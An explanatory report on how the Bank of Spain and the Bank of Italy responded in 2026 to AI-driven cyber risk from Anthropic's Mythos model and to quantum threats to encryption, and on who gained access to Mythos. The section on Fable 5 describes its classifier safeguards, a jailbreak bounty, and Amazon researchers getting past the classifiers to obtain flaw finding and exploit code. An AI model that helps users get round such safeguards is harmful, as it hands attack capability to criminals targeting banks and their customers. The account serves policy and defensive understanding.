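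Many banks now offer instant transfers by phone, so people can also move money faster than they could for most of the period from 2005 to 2017. Deposit insurance, which in the EU covers up to €100,000 per customer at each bank, is less reassuring than usual in this situation because it protects people if their bank fails, but not if the bank is sound and they cannot reach their money for a week.

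Community Banking Connections cites a report which found that a coordinated attack on several small banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could disrupt the large-scale borrowing that banks use to fund themselves and so harm other institutions. Small banks are likely to have the least money for security, so this is more realistic than an attack that disables several very large banks.

### Rising costs and losses at borrowers

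The remaining channels are slower. The Bank of Spain expected that if severe attacks kept happening, banks would spend more on security, and more often. Some would also pay more for funding, since depositors and investors who doubt a bank will want higher interest. For a bank with €10 billion in deposits, an extra 0.2 percentage points of interest would cost €20 million a year.

Banks could also lose money when cyberattacks hit their customers. A manufacturer that ransomware shuts down for a month may miss its loan payments, and its bonds may fall in value. The Bank of Spain cites two studies in which companies with greater exposure to cyberattacks were less profitable. This is a correlation, and badly run companies may be both easier to hack and less profitable.

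None of these costs would cause a crisis alone, but they reduce the profits a bank uses to absorb other losses. A bank that had spent two years dealing with attacks would be less able to withstand a jump in energy prices, for example.

Attacks can also have the opposite effect. *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness* (Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 banking crisis, the shares of banks that had previously suffered a cyberattack did better than those of other banks. This fits with their lower exposure to the weaknesses that worsened the turmoil. The researchers suggest that supervisors had been stricter with these banks after the attacks.

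This is indirect evidence, since it concerns share prices in a crisis unrelated to hacking. But the Bank of Spain similarly thought that greater exposure could lead banks to strengthen their defences and supervisors to adjust their rules. It cited research suggesting that minimum standards encourage banks to invest in security. These changes take time, so they would help against a slow series of attacks but not one large wave.

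### Access, coordination and existing rules

The recommendation that attracted most attention concerned access to Mythos. The Bank of Spain wrote that firms outside the United States needed access to Project Glasswing or something similar because the risks were global. It also wanted regular exchanges between companies and authorities, and global arrangements to test new technologies and share the findings.

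Wider access could protect US banks as well as European ones, because banks in different countries pay one another every day. The Bank of Spain warned that attacks on less prepared banks could spread through these connections. A US bank that has fixed its own flaws can still lose incoming payments when a bank in Madrid goes offline, as Bank B did in the example above. But each additional organisation with access increases the risk that the model leaks or that an employee misuses it. The Bank of Spain did not say how many firms should get access or who should choose them.

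The Bank of Spain suggested international coordination through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and recommends policies to its members. Four days later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the FSB on the flaws Mythos had found, according to *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera* (2026), a study published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas.

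The Bank of Spain also wanted Europe to develop strong capabilities of its own in these technologies, so that it would depend less on others for its defence. The US order in June against foreign access strengthened the case for this. But access was the more urgent of the two requests, because the Bank expected AI to affect cyber security within one to three years, and Europe is unlikely to build a rival to the best US models in that time.

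The Bank of Spain considered the current regulatory frameworks, including DORA, "conceptually sound" and saw no need for new regimes. The ECB had already made resistance to cyberattacks a priority of its bank supervision for 2026–28. In November 2025 the FSB published a review of Spain. According to Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber-resilience*, the FSB found that the Spanish authorities had given cyber-resilience significant attention but recommended further improvement.

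The weakness was in the assumptions behind the rules, which were written for slower and less automated attackers. A bank's crisis plan might assume, for instance, that one supplier fails for a day, and an updated plan would have to consider three failing for a week. The Bank of Spain's own example was threat-led penetration testing, where it wrote that testers must be able to imitate the most sophisticated attackers, including those who use models such as Mythos. This recommendation partly depends on the one about access, since a European testing firm can imitate such an attacker only if it has a comparable model.

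Banks themselves received fairly general advice. They should:

- work with their suppliers to test new software more thoroughly before using it
- find and fix flaws faster, with the help of AI where possible
- watch network activity and access rights more closely
- divide their networks into more separate parts

The report contained no deadlines, unlike the guide that India's CERT-In published eleven days later. But the Bank of Spain came closer than APRA or SEBI to admitting that speed and caution conflict. It noted that banks using AI for defence would have to make decisions faster, and that the technical quality of the resulting fixes was uncertain.

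The Bank of Spain also criticised AI developers for revealing too little about their models. In an index compiled by researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, developers scored 41% on average for transparency, 17 points lower than in 2024. The bank thought delays to the EU's AI Act were not helping. The index doesn't focus on hacking skills, but the complaint is relevant because a supervisor can hardly judge a threat when the developer holds most of the information.

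### The case against alarm

The Bank of Spain began its conclusions by warning against "alarmist interpretations" of how cyber risks could affect financial stability. It saw no evidence that either quantum computing or models such as Mythos posed an immediate systemic threat. It stressed that nobody had fully validated what Mythos could do, and that it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

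These cautions are as much a part of the Bank of Spain's position as its request for access. They are consistent with the evidence, because AISI's tests used weakly defended networks and did not come close to a prolonged attack on several large banks.

The Bank of Spain reported "no evidence" in May 2026, but it had little opportunity to find evidence either way, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were secret and few outsiders could use the model. A central bank also has a good reason to sound calm, since a frightening report could scare depositors into making some of the withdrawals it warns about. The reassurance may still be right, but readers learn less from it than they would from a neutral observer's.

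The Bank of Spain wrote that new technology spreads quickly, leaving banks limited time to prepare. In a table, it rated the probability that AI would affect cyber security as "high", because such models are easy to obtain and both legitimate users and criminals adopt them quickly. That rating applies to more and faster attacks, not to a financial crisis.

### Quantum computing

The Bank of Spain thought quantum computing might change cyber security even more than AI, but later and with less certainty. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can, including some whose difficulty protects the world's payments.

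When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank rely on public-key cryptography. The bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to send it a secret message or check its signature, and keeps a matching private key to itself. In one common scheme, working out the private key means finding two large prime numbers from their product. An ordinary computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but finding them from a product of several hundred digits is practically impossible for it. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it, and its owner could then read encrypted messages or sign a payment order in the bank's name.

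Post-quantum cryptography replaces these schemes with others that should be hard for both kinds of computer. It runs on ordinary machines, so banks can start before anyone has built a dangerous quantum computer. The Bank of Spain compared the two technologies roughly as follows:

| | AI | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | High in general use, with new hacking abilities emerging | Low to medium, mostly experimental |
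| Effect on security | Finds and exploits software flaws faster, but may also improve defences | Could break current encryption on systems that have not switched |
| Time frame | One to three years | Medium to long term, uncertain |
| Probability | High | Medium to low |

The Bank of Spain considered the quantum threat more credible after two papers from March 2026 suggested that breaking some public-key schemes would take a much smaller quantum computer than researchers had thought. One of them put the requirement as low as 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Building such a machine is still difficult because qubits make frequent errors, lose their state easily and need extreme physical conditions. The Bank of Spain therefore asked banks to prepare, but not to switch encryption immediately. It wanted them to list where they use each kind of encryption, decide who is responsible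 for it and talk to their suppliers.

How soon a bank has to start switching to quantum-resistant encryption depends on what it is protecting. Criminals can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. If a bank's records must stay secret for ten years and the switch takes six, records encrypted just before the switch ends must stay safe until sixteen years from now. A quantum computer that arrives in twelve years could expose them. For payment orders, the bank only has to finish the switch before a quantum computer exists, because nobody gains much by forging the signature on a payment that went through long ago.

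Estimates of that date vary widely. In September Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said quantum computing could be widely available by 2030, according to Jornal Económico's *BCE adverte que o risco quântico para a criptografia é uma realidade* (2026). This is much sooner than the "medium to long term" in the Bank of Spain's table. If he is right, a bank that needs six years to switch will not finish in time.

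The table also separates the two technologies too sharply, treating AI as a danger to software and quantum computing as a danger to encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found with AI. They had informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

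AI can therefore threaten encryption without a quantum computer. This could also complicate the switch to post-quantum schemes, since a scheme that resists quantum computers may still have a mathematical weakness that an AI model can find. The list of encryption methods that the Bank of Spain asked for is useful whether the threat comes from AI or quantum computers, because a bank that knows where it uses a scheme can replace it sooner. El Plural's *España ante la amenaza de la IA* (2026) reports that US warnings about AI and encryption were speeding up the Spanish government's plans to renew the digital security of public administrations.

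### The agreement with Portugal and the autumn report

After May, the Bank of Spain's most visible work on the subject was with the Bank of Portugal. In early June their governors, José Luis Escrivá and Álvaro Santos Pereira, met the heads of leading banks from both countries to discuss AI and the digital euro, according to *Bancos centrais de Portugal e Espanha juntam principais bancos dos dois países* (Teixeira Alves, 2026).

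The central banks of Portugal and Spain then reached a formal agreement at a meeting in Lisbon on 22 and 23 October. Teixeira Alves (2026), in *Banco de Portugal e Banco de Espanha lançam cooperação para acelerar transição*, reports that it is meant to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography and reflects both banks' concern about what quantum computing could do to financial systems. The title of the press release from Banco de España (2026) also mentions cyber security risks in general. It refers to "quantum cryptography", though that term normally means using quantum physics itself to protect messages. On 4 December, RTP's *Banco de Portugal e Espanha trabalham em conjunto para reforçar segurança digital* (2026) described an agreement between the two banks to protect customers' money and data from cyberattacks, which seems to be part of the same cooperation.

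Working together makes sense for neighbouring countries whose banks do a lot of business with each other. Both sides of a payment have to use the same encryption, so a Spanish bank gains little from changing the encryption on its payment connections before its partners do.

The Bank of Spain returned to cyber risk in its autumn financial stability report on 3 December. It warned that AI and quantum computing could disrupt payments, according to *Spain, Portugal eye quantum-proof encryption to protect payments*, a Reuters report (Aguado, 2026). A quantum-related failure at critical infrastructure or a technology supplier could "undermine confidence and spread across the financial system". The May box described the same scenario with a different technology as the cause. The day before the autumn report, OpenAI, Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare had called on organisations to adopt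 quantum-resistant encryption urgently.

The Bank of Spain said central banks should use their regulatory and supervisory powers to find and reduce such risks. It announced that it would closely monitor the risks from AI in the coming quarters. This is milder than the RBI's request that banks prove they follow the rules, though the ECB would mostly be the one to make such demands of Spain's largest banks.

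Much of the coverage concerned another AI risk, which Aguado explains is that AI companies may earn less than investors expect and that share prices could fall sharply. Europa Press' *Banco de España avisa de que geopolítica, IA y deuda pueden desatar nuevos riesgos* (2026) lists AI in its headline with geopolitics and debt. La Crónica del Henares' *Banco de España* (2026) reports that Spanish banks had a capital ratio of 14.1% and could withstand a worse war in the Middle East with oil at $221 a barrel. This capital absorbs losses on loans and investments, but it does not help a bank send payments while its supplier is offline.

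## The Bank of Italy's talks with AI developers, 29 May 2026

Fabio Panetta, Governor of the Bank of Italy, gave the last of the four warnings on 29 May 2026 in his Concluding Remarks, a speech on the economy that the Governor delivers each year with the bank's annual report. Three days earlier, the ECB had called Europe's banks to a meeting about Mythos, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB convenes European banks to tackle cyber threat by Claude Mythos*. Panetta spoke mostly about the war in the Persian Gulf, weak growth and Italy's low productivity, which he hoped AI would help to raise. Technology and cyber risks took up less than two pages of the speech.

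In Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026), Panetta said the bank was in contact with the "leading global developers" of AI. It wanted to use new models properly, once they became publicly accessible, to protect its own systems and those of Italian financial firms. It had also recently begun discussing the subject with national authorities, financial firms and the firms' technology suppliers.

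Panetta said there had been news in recent weeks of models that could detect vulnerabilities with "unprecedented speed and depth". He said banks could use them to patch faster, but criminals could put the same ability to more effective use, especially against firms with inadequate safeguards.

### The names that Reuters added

Panetta named neither Anthropic nor Mythos. Both names come from a Reuters report of the same day. Za, in *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks*, also changed some smaller details:

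| Subject | Panetta's text | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | "Leading global developers" | "Companies such as Anthropic" |
| Models | Advanced models recently in the news | Mythos, as the recent focus of supervisors' concerns |
| Suppliers' responsibility | "Similar" to that of banks | "The same" as that of banks |
| Bank profits | Strong | Record |

Panetta almost certainly had Mythos in mind, since it had been the main news of this kind for seven weeks. It is less certain that Anthropic was among the companies his staff had spoken to. Reuters may have confirmed this with the bank, but it gave no source.

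Za also describes Mythos as designed to find flaws in code, though Anthropic called that skill a by-product of general improvements. Panetta referred to "models", in the plural, which fits Anthropic's account better than the idea of a single security product.

### What the contacts were for

Panetta stated the purpose of the contacts but did not say when they had begun, whether the developers had shared any information about flaws, or whether anyone had tested an Italian bank's systems. He also did not mention an agreement with any company.

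Panetta's wording suggests that the bank was preparing for a public release rather than negotiating for early access. Unlike the Bank of Spain, he did not ask for access to Project Glasswing in his speech, though he may have done so in private.

Preparing for a release helps a bank even if it gets the model no sooner than anyone else. Suppose a bank waits until the day of release to check the contract, decide which data the model can access and train its staff, and this takes two months. A criminal needs only an account, so he could search for flaws for two months before the bank starts. If the bank does this work beforehand, both can start on the same day. The criminal still has an advantage because the bank has to patch the flaws it finds, but the bank has lost less time.

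The central bank also had to think about its own security. It helps run the payment systems that banks use to settle with one another, so an attack on it could affect many banks that had patched all their own software.

### More incidents, but of what kind?

To support his warning, Panetta said that Italian banks had 80% more technology incidents in 2023–25 than in the previous three years, including twice as many cyber incidents. The banks suffered no significant losses, but he thought the incidents revealed vulnerabilities that "should not be underestimated".

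According to an endnote, the counts also include payment institutions and electronic money institutions, which issue products such as prepaid cards and digital wallets. Panetta did not say how much of the increase came from banks and how much from these other firms. If many new payment firms opened in those years, incidents could have risen without any bank becoming less safe.

The wider category also includes ordinary faults, such as an update that stops an app from working. In an invented example, if the first period had 100 incidents, 30 of them cyber incidents, the second would have 180, including 60 cyber incidents. Other incidents would have risen from 70 to 120, so the cyber share would grow only from 30% to 33%. Whatever the true starting share, it grew by about a ninth, so attacks became only slightly more prominent among the problems firms reported.

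Panetta gave no absolute numbers, so cyber incidents could have doubled from 20 to 40 or from 500 to 1,000. He compared three-year totals, which don't show whether incidents were still rising at the end of 2025. Firms may also have started reporting more of them after DORA's rules on serious incidents took effect in January 2025.

The figures cannot show any effect of Mythos, because the period they cover ended more than three months before Anthropic announced the model. Like Verizon's data on breaches, they show a problem that was already growing. Attackers could already use weaker AI models by then, but the figures don't separate attacks that involved AI from those that didn't. The endnote adds that cyber risks were also increasing worldwide, so the cause may not be specific to Italy.

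The absence of significant losses is only partly reassuring. A bank may lose very little money if its customers can't pay their bills for a day, and the Bank of Spain expected cyber incidents to harm mainly banks' reputation and liquidity.

Panetta mentioned only in passing that the bank's supervisors had found shortcomings in how firms managed these risks. He did not describe the shortcomings, but they are more relevant to whether firms could cope with faster attackers than a count of past incidents is.

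### Responsibility and money

Panetta said that financial firms are responsible for protecting their systems and keeping them running, even when a supplier operates them. Suppliers have similar responsibilities.

Panetta warned that supply chains with many tiers and few providers can turn a local disruption into a wide one. For example, if a small bank and forty others rent their online banking from the same supplier, a serious flaw in the supplier's program leaves them all waiting for the same patch. The small bank can't repair the program, so in practice its responsibility is to choose the supplier carefully, agree in the contract how fast the supplier must fix flaws, and have another way to serve customers if the program has to be shut down.

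It is less clear what "similar responsibilities" means for suppliers. A bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital, but it has much less power over a software company. DORA places the most important suppliers under European oversight, which leaves out many smaller ones. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the Bank of Italy has since begun inspecting technology suppliers on site, including some not classified as critical. The firm, which sells advice on the inspections, writes that they are already significantly affecting suppliers and their clients. The inspections are a more concrete step than anything Panetta announced in May.

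Panetta said that each firm's executive bodies, rather than its technicians, must set up sound governance and controls, make clear who is responsible for what, and draw up plans for acting quickly. APRA had asked for much the same in April, in far more detail.

Panetta then argued that banks should invest in infrastructure and staff while profits are strong. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, made the same argument to the European Parliament on 2 July, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*. The timing is sensible because Panetta expected the war to make loans harder to repay, and a bank will find it more difficult to start a long security programme once its profits have fallen.

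The argument is strongest for large banks, which need it least. Panetta said that the biggest Italian groups already spend about as much on technology as their main European peers, while small firms, with some notable exceptions, lag behind. Small banks are also less profitable. A security team that costs €2 million a year would take 0.2% of the profits of a bank that earns €1 billion, but 20% of the profits of one that earns €10 million.

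Small banks' capital averaged 18.6% of their risk-weighted assets, so many could absorb a few years of lower profits. They could also share the cost of security by buying it from a common supplier, though this would add to the concentration that worried Panetta. He did not say how small banks should handle this trade-off, although they are the ones the Bank of Italy supervises directly.

### Angeloni's case for a European response

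A week later Ignazio Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, argued in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* (2026) that national efforts would not be enough. He said Panetta's speech expressed alarm in "the usual veiled language" of central bankers.

Angeloni suspected that Anthropic's announcement was partly marketing, but he thought there was enough evidence to take it seriously. He overstated Anthropic's claim, writing that the company said Mythos could get past most of the cyber defences of large corporations. Neither Anthropic's findings nor AISI's tests supported a claim that strong.

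Anthropic had just extended access to organisations in more countries, including Italy. Angeloni thought this made checks on banks possible but also more urgent, because wider circulation increased the risk of the model reaching people who would misuse it. He wanted the ECB to lead a one-off review of banks' defences, with a short deadline and outside technical help, if possible from Anthropic.

The results would feed into the annual supervisory review that determines how much capital each bank must hold. A bank with poor defences could therefore face a higher requirement. That prospect gives its directors a reason to pay for repairs, though the extra capital wouldn't itself fix any flaws.

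Angeloni also wanted banks to use Mythos and similar tools to build a better security system, as well as to find and remove existing flaws. For example, a review could patch fifty flaws in an old payment program, but the program would still trust every instruction it received. Banks would have to redesign the program to remove that weakness, which takes much longer than a review with a short deadline.

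Finally, Angeloni thought banks should share what they learned instead of using it to compete, because in a closely connected system one bank's vulnerability is a vulnerability of the whole. The Bank of Spain, by contrast, thought an isolated incident was unlikely to cause a crisis, and the American attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied supports that view. But sharing makes sense even if Angeloni exaggerated, because banks that run the same software have the same flaws.

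The case for European coordination is strong for large banks that operate in several countries, but Angeloni's plan has two weaknesses. Anthropic would help judge a danger that its own products are meant to address, so supervisors would need other advisers as well. A review led by the ECB would naturally concentrate on the largest groups, while Panetta's remarks suggest that the smaller banks, which would still depend on the Bank of Italy, are further behind.

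### The committee's advice in June

On 18 June, Panetta chaired a meeting of Italy's macroprudential committee, which brings together the Bank of Italy, the Treasury and the supervisors of securities markets, insurers and pension funds. The minutes, *Verbale della riunione del 18 giugno 2026* (Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali, 2026), are more direct than his speech. They record that members discussed how the most advanced models could soon make cyberattacks more likely, with potentially significant effects on individual firms and financial stability.

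They considered it essential that firms look for vulnerabilities promptly, including with AI models already widely available. Some of the authorities had already urged the firms they supervise to do so. In May, Panetta had talked about preparing for models that were not yet public. The committee's advice was more useful to a small bank because it could follow the advice without waiting for access to Anthropic's model.

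Existing models are only a partial substitute, however, because those that David and Gervais tested usually missed the flaws linked to Mythos. A bank that finds no flaws with such a model can't conclude that its systems have none. But a search may well find some flaws that an attacker with the same model would also have found.

### A report due by 31 December

Panetta spoke about AI again in two speeches in July. On 2 July he opened a conference on innovation with *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development* (Panetta, 2026). He spoke about the economic promise of AI and did not discuss cyber risk. A footnote cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of new models for AI agents.

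On 15 July Panetta spoke to the Italian Banking Association. He opened the speech, *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation* (Panetta, 2026), by saying that AI was supporting investment and trade while the war pushed up energy prices. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banks* summarised his view of AI as "primarily an opportunity".

The Bank of Italy took its firmest step two days later, when it published a notice to the market, *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026), inviting the firms it supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and the security of their computer systems. DB Formazione's *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), the programme of an industry training course, describes the request in more detail. The Bank of Italy and IVASS, the insurance supervisor, asked banks, other financial firms and insurers to assess how the most advanced AI affects their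 cyber security. Each firm must report by 31 December 2026 on its exposure and on whether its safeguards are adequate.

The course covers listing computer systems by importance, managing patches, scanning for flaws with AI and testing against more realistic attacks. It also covers supplier contracts, the composition of the board, the firm's formal statement of how much risk it will accept, and requests from European authorities.

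With this request, the Bank of Italy went beyond a general appeal and asked for something it can check. India's central bank had already made such a request and gave its banks only until the end of June to respond, with a plan for closing any gaps. The Italian firms had five and a half months, a long time when attackers may need only days to exploit a new flaw. But 31 December is the deadline for the report, and firms can fix their most serious problems before then.

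Firms will be judging their own defences in these reports and have reason to call them adequate. The Bank of Italy can compare the answers of similar firms and send inspectors to any firm whose answers look too optimistic. If a firm reported a weakness, its directors would also find it hard to claim later that they had not known about it.

At a Ukrainian and Polish central bank conference in September, Panetta called AI a challenge for central banks and a driver of growth, according to Rossi's *Bankitalia, Panetta avverte* (2026). On 9 October the bank held a seminar in Rome on advanced AI models and digital resilience (Banca d'Italia, *Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). In late November the bank and the supervisors of markets, insurers and pension funds signed an agreement with the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police,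 to coordinate better and exchange information to protect the financial system's stability and digital security (Banca d'Italia, *Le Autorità DORA e la Guardia di Finanza rafforzano la collaborazione*, 2026).

Banca d'Italia's *Rilevazione sull'IT nel settore bancario italiano* (2026), a survey of technology and security in Italian banks, also came out in November, but it covers 2025, so it can't show how banks responded to Mythos. The reports due at the end of December should give the Bank of Italy more recent information, though it has not promised to publish them.

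## Who was allowed to use Mythos, April to December 2026

Large US banks could use Mythos from April. The main British banks were still waiting for access in mid-July, and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not start testing the model until September. Anthropic chose the users, but the US government had a growing say. In June, the government forced the company to switch off its newest models for everyone.

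### US banks first

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named in April, but others also had access. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, based on press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the bank BNY was already testing Mythos alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access.

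On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Ten days later, people familiar with the plans said European and British banks might have to wait days or weeks, according to a Reuters story carried by the Cyprus Mail (2026).

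The US government seems to have caused the delay. Payment Expert (2026) reported on 19 May that it had intervened after weeks of talks between Anthropic and European banks. The government feared that Mythos's strong hacking capabilities could reach malicious users or spread too widely abroad.

### Requests from Brussels and an offer from OpenAI

On 5 May the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said the European Commission had met Anthropic and was studying what Mythos meant for EU policy, according to *European Commission in talks with Anthropic on Mythos* (Singh, 2026). Later that month, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access. One person familiar with the plans said the US government would probably have to approve it, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

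The Bank of Spain's call for access in mid-May was therefore part of a wider campaign. Thirty members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission, asking it to get the model for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined because of short notice. Anthropic did agree to brief the Financial Stability Board on the flaws it had found, but this would not let banks use the model to search their own systems.

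By 11 May, OpenAI was in talks with the European Commission about access to a model comparable to Mythos, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. It also gave nine large UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. NatWest and Santander already had it under existing contracts. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, told the BBC that the company did not want to "hide [5.5 Cyber] away", though access would stay limited, as Retail Banker International reports.

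The offer extended to financial firms in the EU, Japan and Canada, according to DIGIT. Cyber Daily reports that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, accepted it but expected her country's banks to get Mythos as well.

British banks thus had no access to Mythos but could still use similar tools. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits, so a bank with OpenAI's model could find many of the flaws in its own systems but probably had more trouble judging which of them an attacker could use.

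Some European banks also wanted a European supplier. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, was helping the French company Mistral develop a cyber security model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

### The extension of 2 June

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 it already had. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the new group's industries. Many members maintain software that other organisations depend on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

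Anthropic did not name the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Australia, India, Italy and Spain, the four countries whose authorities had just warned their banks. But a country on the list did not necessarily have a bank in the programme, and finance was not among the industries Anthropic highlighted.

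The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed access for the government and private companies, according to Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. Capital Brief then contacted nearly 40 companies and agencies, and none would confirm that they had the model. None of the four biggest banks had it yet. After the announcement, new members still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

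Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join and would be the first EU body to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson said the conditions were "still being agreed".

### Fable 5, the public version

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions that differ in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing members, who could switch to it from Mythos Preview at less than half the price.

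Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. Fable will tidy up the code that calculates interest for a bank's programmer, but if she asks it to find a flaw in the login page and prove that an attacker could use it, the classifiers send the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and she is notified. The same happens when a criminal makes that request, because the classifiers can't reliably distinguish him from the programmer. Anthropic said requests were redirected in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking.

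The fear of a public release that Nagaraju had voiced a month earlier had come true only in part. Anyone could now pay for a model of this class, but safeguards blocked its strongest hacking capabilities unless users got past them. Banks outside Glasswing did not get those capabilities for their own defence either.

On 2 June Anthropic still considered its safeguards too weak for a general release, but a week later it called them "robust enough". It had described the problem as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it had solved only the first part. It deliberately blocked many harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner.

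Anthropic offered outsiders a reward for breaking the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a range of forbidden tasks. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

### The US order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

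The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and nobody outside the company has published a repeat of the comparison.

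Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The US government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Foreign Glasswing members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

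The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so some early testers, including the US companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older model, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that ENISA was cut off, though it may never have started using Mythos, since it was still negotiating its conditions in early June.

By 14 July Anthropic had begun to give Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but Britain's big banks still had no date for access, three months after White had said "next week". Harriet Rees, the finance ministry's adviser on AI in banking, said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the local operations of US lenders. Rees argued in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers) that Britain should build its own AI and form ties with AI companies in countries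 such as France and China.

### From invitations to applications

ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the first announcement. OpenAI had been much quicker to give the agency access to its models. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA doesn't supervise banks or maintain their software, so its tests may improve the advice banks receive but won't find the flaws in the banks' private code.

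Meanwhile Anthropic was moving away from choosing members one by one. In August it made Mythos 5's security skills available through products from other security companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, mainly for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it opened applications to security teams in general. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, each with different safeguards:

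| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems | The riskiest authorised tests, for example on power grids or transfers between banks | None |

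Most banks would need only the first level. A large bank with its own penetration testers could apply for the second, which allows up to 75 users. Outside testing firms can apply too, but need separate approval before they work for clients. This partly meets what the Bank of Spain wanted, since a European testing firm that Anthropic accepts can now imitate an attacker with a model like Mythos.

Existing Glasswing members move to the third level. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applications for it. A European central bank that wanted to run the riskiest tests on the systems banks use to pay one another would therefore need a review involving a foreign government.

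The current restricted version is Mythos 5.2. It again shares its underlying model with a public version, Fable 5.2, and costs about a third of what Mythos Preview did. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that it scored 76.3% on one of the company's hacking tests. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's general range, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. What the public can do with such models now depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

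### Wide or narrow access

Supporters of wider access argue that more defenders would find their flaws before attackers do. This argument is most convincing for software that a bank wrote itself. When Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, every bank gets the patch. But if a bank in Milan wrote its own loan program, nobody else will search it for flaws, because nobody else has the code. By favouring software makers, Anthropic could protect many banks at once, but only from flaws in the products they share.

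The flaws that US banks found and patched with Mythos in the spring support this argument, but banks without Mythos could have done a good deal of this work with weaker tools. Within three weeks, users of Claude Security, which then ran on the public Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's open-source project had produced far fewer patches by then, probably because a company that scans its own code doesn't have to wait for an overworked volunteer to fix it.

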